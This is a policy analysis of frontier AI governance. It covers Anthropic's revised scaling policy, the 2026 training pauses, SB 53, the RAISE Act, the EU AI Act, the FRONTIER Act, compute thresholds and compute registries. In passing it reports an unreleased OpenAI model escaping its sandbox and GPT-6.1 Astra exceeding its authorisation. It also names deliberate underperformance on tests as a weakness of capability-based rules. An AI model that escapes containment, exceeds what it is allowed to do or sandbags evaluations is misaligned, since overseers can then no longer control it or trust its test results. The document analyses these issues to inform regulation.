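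The argument against a company pausing on its own is that this would not prevent the danger, because a rival would soon build a similar model. Customers and staff would also move to less careful companies, and the careful one would lose influence over how the industry behaves. Amodei calls the strategy behind this argument a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company that shows responsible practices are possible puts pressure on others to copy them, and that the pressure is stronger if the company is in the lead.

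Anthropic kept a narrower commitment for when it is ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists what else remains: a report on overall risk every three to six months, a roadmap of safety goals that the company may change, and points at which senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could veto a big advance. He found no condition that a model must meet before release.

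Mowshowitz objects that the old policy was valuable because it constrained Anthropic. If a promise became burdensome, the company would have had to keep it anyway or admit breaking it. Under the new policy, Anthropic must make a strong argument that a model is safe, but it also decides whether the argument is strong. He also worries that a company with no duty to pause will not maintain the practical ability to do so.

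Holden Karnofsky, who explained the change for Anthropic, said such policies aim to force the company to improve its safeguards, to try out practices that others could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks version 3.0 still serves these aims. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei later told Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the change was necessary for flexibility.

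Anthropic is probably right that an indefinite pause by one company would achieve little while several rivals are close behind. Its reasoning is weaker against a short pause. For example, it could have promised to stop for up to three months, which would have limited its losses and still given it time to repair its safeguards. Anthropic also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below its thresholds. That promise had no exception for a company whose rivals carry on, so the new text fits poorly with it.

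However, nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge under pressure. If not, the company is at least being more honest in the new text.

### The pauses of 2026

In the months that followed, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down.

OpenAI acted first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, while its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI says that halting training and testing after the September escape hurt its competitive position.

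On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". The company wants to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and is moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models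 to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security can keep up.

The frameworks required some of these steps more clearly than others.

| Step | Did the developer's framework require it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training in August | Not clearly. Capabilities trigger the framework's rules, and escapes do not. But OpenAI had just said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development. |
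| OpenAI stops training and testing in September | Probably, at least for Astra. OpenAI had rated it Critical, and an escape is evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably, if the model was at least High in cybersecurity. The framework then requires safeguards against a model pursuing the wrong goals, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether they are sufficient. |
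| Anthropic delays pretraining | No. The company gave no threshold or incident as the cause. |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | Apparently not, since its policy has no gate before release. |

Anthropic slowed down anyway about nine months after it removed its pledge to pause. This is good evidence that a framework's text can understate how cautious a company will be, but weaker evidence that the company will be cautious next time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

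The slowdown was also partial. Anthropic continued small-scale research during the delay. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that in November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair, since six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. OpenAI's pauses came after incidents that had drawn the attention of journalists and legislators, so public pressure may have produced some of the restraint that people hoped would come from frameworks.

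### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model above a compute threshold, and it covers internal deployment as well as public release. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This addresses the unexplained revisions that the SaferAI study criticised, but a company can still weaken or remove a promise, and the original promise is then no longer enforceable.

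Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious risks. It doesn't require an outside audit, but the framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators had passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, by June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared state laws with a federal draft. In a Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count Illinois and New York as following California's model.

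In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. They can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to send a framework to the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Office sees the full framework even if the public does not. The Code also expects signatories to use independent outside evaluators unless, for example, a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe. The Commission can restrict or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

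For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. A single Californian fine of $1 million would barely affect the company, which takes in that much about every ten minutes. Californian law may still have some effect through publicity and lawsuits, because a finding that a company broke its own safety policy would embarrass it and help anyone suing it.

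Fining developers for breaking their own commitments also gives them an incentive to word those commitments vaguely. A company's lawyers would presumably prefer "may consider pausing" to "will pause". Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin complained that the compliance framework was weaker and contained nothing binding about internal deployment. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility. In his commentary on Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz sees the separate framework as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and use another in practice. If courts enforce only the document written for the law, Anthropic's more ambitious promises will stay voluntary.

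Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's approach as a way to gather evidence. Because companies have most of the technical knowledge, the law leaves it to them to design their safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. Legislators can then write stricter rules with a better idea of what works. The report advises California to build capacity for outside evaluation, ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. This plan is reasonable if danger grows slowly enough for legislators to learn from the evidence.

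### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic immediately committed to one of his proposals, which was to host embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's). OpenAI promised to do the same. METR has since studied Anthropic from inside, and OpenAI has admitted four organisations.

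Embedded evaluators can ask what a vague promise means in practice and see whether staff follow it. They can also notice problems that a company leaves out of its reports. But at both companies they have less access than employees do, which Mowshowitz attributes to the valuable secrets the companies have to protect. The company also chooses its evaluators, negotiates what they may publish and can decline to invite them back. The evaluators have no power to stop a training run.

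Amodei now wants the law to require all frontier companies to accept such evaluators, under a system similar to bank supervision. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal, would go further and place federal examiners inside the companies. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while a model was still in development. The proposal notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in contractors' factories. Government examiners would be harder for a company to dismiss, but they would need pay and expertise competitive with the industry's.

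### Who would set the thresholds?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The White House also completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published it. Outsiders can't hold companies to the framework's standards until they can read them.

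In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and many other organisations asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government. They argued in a joint letter that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies are following even their own commitments (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory independent audits and wanted states to stay free to pass stricter laws.

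The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would also create a public registry of large frontier developers and require an annual check on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit.

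The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a bill that would let the government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge the order at a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify it. A developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. These consequences are much stronger than California's. In return, the bill would stop states from placing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

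The unsigned proposal for federal examiners would take the choice of thresholds away from companies. Federal laboratories, security agencies and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as the US government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. They would have six months to publish the levels. With a common scale, the same model could no longer cross a threshold under one company's framework but none under another's. But six months seems very short, given how much trouble developers have had defining and testing their own thresholds.

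In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess risk when they begin training a frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. All frontier companies would host embedded evaluators. Developers would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor. Regulators could also stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until safety had improved enough to match. A qualified agency would set those thresholds, but Amodei doesn't suggest values for them.

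Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they obey the regulations. This differs from a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which leaked in the autumn. Calvin objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a model. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. His November essay is a clearer commitment, but the company's lobbying on an actual bill will be better evidence of what it wants.

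OpenAI published its proposal for shared thresholds on the same day as Amodei's essay. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind. Anthropic gave this problem as its reason for dropping the pledge to pause. A rule covering all the leading developers would largely remove that excuse.

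### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei proposes that a developer should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is now trying a 14-day version on itself. Amodei aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement while letting developers continue to use AI as an assistant.

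The effect depends on how fast AI research becomes. If a model needs c days to help produce its successor and must first wait w days, the number of generations in a year is

365 / (c + w)

| Days a model needs to help build its successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

If each generation takes 90 days to develop, Anthropic's two-week wait makes little difference. If development took only 10 days, a 90-day wait would reduce the number of generations from 36 a year to fewer than four. The longer wait therefore slows development most when it would otherwise be fastest. It also gives people time to study each model before it helps to build another.

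The calculation leaves out research that the previous model could continue during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller. A developer might also avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable" by itself, or it might make each generation a bigger step. Lawmakers could deal with small steps by measuring total improvement since the last model that waited. They would still need a way to verify, beyond the developer's word, which model had worked on which research.

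### The case against regulation

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that these proposals would make the regulator a single point of failure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

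The state of the federal testing centre, CAISSI, gives his objection some support. Amodei named it as an agency that might set capability thresholds. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress its findings. An agency in that condition could block a safe model for political reasons or approve a dangerous one. More money and legal independence would reduce this danger, but a law that gave the agency new powers without them could increase it.

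How much compliance would burden newcomers depends on the details of the rules. If it cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion and 4% at one that earns $500 million. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which would spare most of them but not those trying to reach the frontier. Some of the burden is justified, since a new company's model can be as dangerous as an established company's.

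The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework would need evaluation methods, measures of recursive self-improvement and a body of certified assessors, none of which exists yet, and it expects them to take years to develop. If audits began before the methods were ready, they could give models official approval without establishing that they were safe. This is a good reason to start with incident reports and access for evaluators, which don't require anyone to know exactly where a model becomes dangerous.

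Companies also object to the cost and intrusion. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about "aggressive" audits and data-sharing requirements in the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Others fear American rules would help China, which would not be bound by them. Amodei shares part of this fear and wants tighter export controls on chips alongside regulation, but he thinks American companies have a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

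Some critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to prioritize AI legislation. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* also quotes Ted Cruz, a leading Republican senator, as hoping for common ground on catastrophic risk. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives, so an override would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40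 in the House. He thinks mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection might attract that much support. Those measures would make it harder for companies to hide broken commitments, but companies would still choose which commitments to make.

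## Why count computing power if the danger lies in capability?

Governments count computing power mainly because they can estimate it before a model exists. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until its developer has at least partly trained it, and by then there are weights to steal. But a FLOP count is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable every year.

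### Counting the operations

The size of a training run follows from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so 40% is a reasonable figure for a large run. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At that rate, they pass 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days, and 10^26 in about 29 days.

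An outsider who knows the number of chips but not their utilisation can still roughly estimate how long training would take. The same cluster would need 39 days to reach 10^26 operations at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%.

A second method starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per weight for every token it reads, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Meta reported that its 2024 model Llama 3.1 had 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). An inspector who has a developer's weight and token counts can check them against the computing power it reports.

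Few organisations can run calculations of this size. A company with 1,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10^25 FLOP and almost eight years to reach 10^26. If it rented the chips at $2 an hour each, the two runs would cost about $14 million and $140 million, not counting salaries, data and failed experiments. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the 2024 report on governing computing power says there are only tens of organisations at the frontier of AI development. A compute threshold therefore exempts almost everyone who works with AI, and a developer can tell in advance whether a planned run will cross it.

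### The legal lines

| Rule | Compute threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it and report serious incidents. |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and must report critical incidents. If its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and follow it. |
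| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Similar duties to California's for large developers. |
| US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, who held the weights, how it protected them and what its safety tests had found. |

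The executive order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 FLOP per second, which is about the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

None of these thresholds was based on evidence that models become dangerous at that level of computing power. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the European threshold was just below the best model of 2023, and the American one was above every model then known. Models above the thresholds were larger than anything people had experience with, which was a sensible reason to examine them more closely. The threshold for biological models is much lower because the link between computing power and danger differs between fields. A model that reads only genetic sequences could be dangerous with a thousandth of the computing power.

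The European rule is more flexible than California's. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### How fast the lines go stale

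Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a result that needs C FLOP today will need C / g^t after t years. The table applies this to a result that first took 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed two years later | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 7.9 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 321 days |
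| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 80 days |
| Sixtyfold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 19 hours |

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, the computing power needed to train a model that is now just above California's threshold will fall close to the European threshold within two years. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the computing power needed will fall well below both thresholds in the same period.

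Estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a given level of performance falls vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that it had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Their interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from a fivefold yearly gain down to less than twofold. In January 2025, Amodei put the rate at about fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combined results from many tests, put it nearer sixfold. Later that year, Aaron Scher argued that it might be as high as sixtyfold for developers catching up to a capability that another developer's model already has.

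Scher's figure is an outlier, but it reflects an important difference between catching up and advancing. A follower can copy a leader's methods, buy better data and train on the outputs of the leader's models, so the compute needed to catch up should fall faster than the compute needed to advance. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many of the largest efficiency gains appear only in large training runs, and that progress for small models has been much slower than people assumed. If this is right, the 1,000-chip company in the table has gained less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. Three- to sixfold a year seems a fair range for planning, and even at threefold, a fixed threshold becomes ten times too high in about two years.

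More training compute doesn't always produce a more capable model, either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was newer and more capable. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from extra reinforcement learning than from a larger first stage of training, and it had neither the time nor the chips to do both at full scale. A legal compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so the drop looks temporary.

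Lawmakers have partly dealt with reinforcement learning, since California counts later training towards the total along with the first stage. But none of the laws counts computation during use, even though a model can do more when it reasons for longer or works alongside copies of itself. None of the operations in Astra's 29-hour attack on a web browser, for example, would count towards a threshold. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, studied additions such as software tools and better prompting. Most improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and they typically cost less than 1% of the original training. With such an addition, a model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained on 1.5 × 10^26.

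Compute thresholds can also miss models trained by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best released model of the time on several tests. It then used about 800,000 examples, including R1's answers, to train smaller models made by other companies, and said that one with 32 billion weights beat OpenAI's o1-mini on various tests. The smaller model had gained much of R1's skill with a tiny fraction of the computation. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than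 $5 million in computing, but a run like DeepSeek's would have cost far less.

### First arrivals and followers

This erosion matters most if the threshold is meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, because a fixed number of FLOP will fail at that within a few years. Compute works much better for catching the first models with that ability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that efficiency gains also help the companies with the most chips, which can use them to build even more capable models. Those companies will therefore probably discover a new danger first, giving everyone else some time to prepare.

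Suppose a leading company reaches a dangerous capability with 10^27 FLOP. A year later, a follower could match it with 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP if training efficiency improves threefold a year, or 1.7 × 10^26 if it improves sixfold. Both figures are still above California's compute threshold. The compute needed would fall below the threshold after about two years at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. In that time, software makers could repair flaws, or laboratories could tighten their checks on orders for genetic material. Distillation could shorten the period considerably, because the follower would not need to repeat the leader's training.

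### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds want to use them only to select models for testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that they are "at best used as an initial filter". By themselves, they would miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large models that have none. The Forum considers capability thresholds a workable compromise because they are more directly related to the danger than a FLOP count and easier to measure than risk. AI lacks the long failure records that let aviation regulators limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

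This division of labour fits what each measure is good at. The compute threshold for testing should be low, because an unnecessary test does far less harm than a missed danger.

In June 2026, Amodei proposed a law of this type in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this to how aviation authorities certify aircraft.

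In a policy framework published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To meet the criteria, a developer would also need more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. The company accepts that dangerous models may eventually need less computation. It wants lawmakers to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually move to thresholds based on capability, The Decoder reported.

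The low threshold has drawn criticism. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from the partisan opinion site Hot Air, includes the complaint that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress also used 10^25, although current frontier models take about 10^27. The threshold would then be 1% of the frontier level, far below California's, and could burden companies far from the frontier.

That is a fair objection to the word "frontier", but a weaker one to the number. At a threefold yearly gain, a result that takes 10^27 FLOP today will take 10^25 in a little over four years, and at a sixfold gain in about two and a half. A law that Congress might not revisit for years needs that kind of margin. The burden on small companies depends more on the money test, which would exempt most of them if the final bill kept it, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. A run of 10^25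 FLOP costs about $14 million in the example above, and a developer could pay for many such runs without coming near $1 billion. The European approach handles this case better, because the Commission can designate a model regardless of its size or its developer's income.

### Limits on computing power itself

Some people would use compute to slow AI development as well as to identify which models need closer scrutiny. A government could cap the size of training runs, or the computing power that a company uses to make its models more capable.

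Such a cap can take effect before a dangerous model exists, and it leaves officials little room for interpretation. But it only slows progress. If computing power and efficiency each grow threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, efficiency would still triple each year under a law that froze computing power, and developers would need two years for the progress they now make in one. To hold capability steady, the cap would have to fall to a third of its value every year. A cap on all development would probably slow progress somewhat more than this example suggests, because researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. A cap on the size of single runs would slow it less, since it would not limit those experiments and would give companies a strong reason to do more of them.

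In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that it may use for development. The government would then measure how capable the best models were and tighten or loosen the limits to match. These compute limits therefore also depend on capability tests, though less heavily, since a mistaken test would lead to a badly set limit rather than the release of a dangerous model.

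As an alternative, they suggest letting companies use a model to automate AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This rule requires only the date training finished and a way to tell which model did the work, not a FLOP count or a test of what the model can do.

They regard all these limits as substitutes for limiting risk directly, which they would prefer. Ideally, independent assessors would estimate each company's contribution to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, and the law would set a maximum, which in their example is 1% per month. A company that stayed just under that limit would accumulate a risk of about 11% in a year (1 − 0.99^12), so the maximum would need to be far lower for most people to accept it. They concede that risk estimates are subjective, which makes such a system easier for a malicious or incompetent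 government to abuse. This is a good argument for cruder limits while the agencies that would judge the risk are weak.

### Blocking by capability

According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei considered limits on the computing power that companies devote to more capable AI in November 2026, but he prefers to let regulators block models based on their capability. According to Hot Air's summary, regulators would also be able to block a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if it posed no imminent danger.

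This doesn't contradict his June proposal, under which compute determines which models must be tested and the test results determine what the government may block. Blocking models based on capability also avoids most of the problems described above. A distilled model, an efficiently trained one and one with better tools would all face the same rule if they could do the same things, and a very large but harmless model wouldn't be blocked.

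However, blocking models based on their capabilities depends entirely on the tests. Unlike a cap on computing power, it would not work if a model deliberately underperformed or if every biology test were saturated. Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block training as well as release, which is hard to do when no one can measure the relevant ability until training is well under way.

OpenAI's perplexity score might help here, because a developer can track it during the first stage of training and stop at an agreed value. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure of capability, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. But the score has the weaknesses Pachocki listed, and outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's published figures because the company calculates them on its internal code.

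A regulator could also use compute to schedule capability tests. Suppose the law required a test at 10^25 FLOP and at every fourfold increase after that. A developer training on 100,000 H100s would have to stop and test after about 3, 12, 46 and 185 days, and could continue only if its safeguards matched the capabilities the tests had found. Anthropic's first policy similarly required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which also counts gains in efficiency. Partly trained models are hard to test because they have not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools, so the regulator would need to leave a margin for what later training adds. It would also have to verify how many chips the developer was using, or the developer could pass 10^26 FLOP while reporting a tenth of that.

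## What would a compute registry record?

A compute registry could range from a list of chips' serial numbers and addresses to a log of every job each chip runs. Researchers and officials have proposed six kinds of record, which together track computing power from the factory to a finished model. The simple records are cheap to keep, but they show only who could build a dangerous model. Identifying who is building one requires the detailed records, which contain secrets that others may try to steal.

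| Record | Main fields | Who reports, and when | Who could read it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Identifier, type, owner, location, transfers | The maker when it produces the chip, then the owner at each transfer | Government | Who has chips, and where? |
| Cluster | Number and type of chips, networking, power, operator | The operator, when the cluster opens and then quarterly | Government | Who could train a leading model? |
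| Cloud customer | Identity, parent company, amount rented | The cloud company, when a customer passes a set size and then monthly | The cloud company, and government for large customers | Who is using someone else's chips? |
| Training run | Developer, dates, FLOP | The developer, before the run and after it | Government | Is anyone training a model large enough to examine? |
| Workload | Purpose, user, chip-hours, model | The company logs every job and publishes totals every two weeks | Auditors read the log, and the public reads the totals | How much computing goes into making AI more capable? |
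| Model | Number of weights, FLOP, training data, test results | The developer, before release and then twice a year | Mainly government | What can the model do, and who is responsible for it? |

Some of the proposals leave the timing open, and for those the table gives a plausible interval.

A fictional example shows what each record adds. Fjordline, a cloud company, installs 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Norway. It rents 80,000 to Larkspur, an AI developer, and 20,000 to a reseller, which rents them out in smaller lots.

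### Chips

A 2024 report on governing computing power, by Girish Sastry and others, proposed that chip makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to an international register. Before the 2024 presidential election, the research group Convergence Analysis worked out the details of an American version, in which makers would register each high-end AI chip and owners would report when it changed hands.

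Registering new chips looks fairly easy. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, so the government could cover nearly all sales by working with two or three companies. Most other designers kept their chips and sold cloud access to them. A register based on sales would miss those chips, so their owners would have to report them when they install them.

Transfers between foreign companies are harder to record. If Fjordline sells 10,000 of its chips to a company in Brazil, Nvidia takes no part in the sale and neither party is American. American law already requires domestic companies to report transfers of military equipment, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for enforcing such a requirement between two foreign companies. The United States could threaten to block American suppliers from selling to anyone who refused to report, including sales of future chips. Allies would probably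 see this as surveillance of their industries.

A register would also have to record chips that fail. If 5% of Fjordline's chips broke each year, 5,000 would leave the register. An owner could report working chips as scrap unless someone confirmed their destruction.

For now, there are only estimates of the world's AI compute. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the global stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which together need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch used financial reports and analysts' estimates because companies often don't disclose exact sales figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Fjordline's chips would be less than 0.7% of that stock. Such an estimate could easily be wrong by more than that, and it doesn't show where any particular chip is.

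From the chip record, an official would learn that Fjordline owns 100,000 chips at a certain address. Larkspur's name would not appear anywhere.

### Clusters

A cluster record includes the speed of the links between chips as well as their number, because one company with 100,000 chips on a fast network can train a leading model, which a thousand companies with 100 chips each cannot easily do. The record should also include fast links to other sites, since developers can now spread training over several data centres. Otherwise, an operator could register one large cluster as several small ones.

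Power use can be used to check the reported number of chips. An H100 draws around 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the servers, networking and cooling is included, so Fjordline's site should draw about 140 megawatts. If it drew 200, an inspector would ask whether the extra 60 megawatts were powering some 43,000 unreported chips. Inefficient cooling or another business in the same building could also explain the difference.

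With this record, officials know that someone at the site could train a leading model and whom to contact, but not who is using the chips.

### Cloud customers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies identify anyone who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model, as banks must identify their customers under "know your customer" rules. The companies would keep records, verify some of what customers report, and in some cases refuse service to those who break the rules.

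Cloud companies already have most of the data a compute registry would record. They track each customer's usage for billing and can see basic technical information about their own hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a frontier model and how much computing it has used. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, whereas demand from a model's users rises and falls during the day. But without access to a customer's code and data, a cloud company cannot tell what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

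The US executive order of October 2023 called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the records to domestic customers who use frontier-scale computing power. That makes sense if the concern is dangerous models, because American developers can build them as easily as foreign ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rules for cloud companies.

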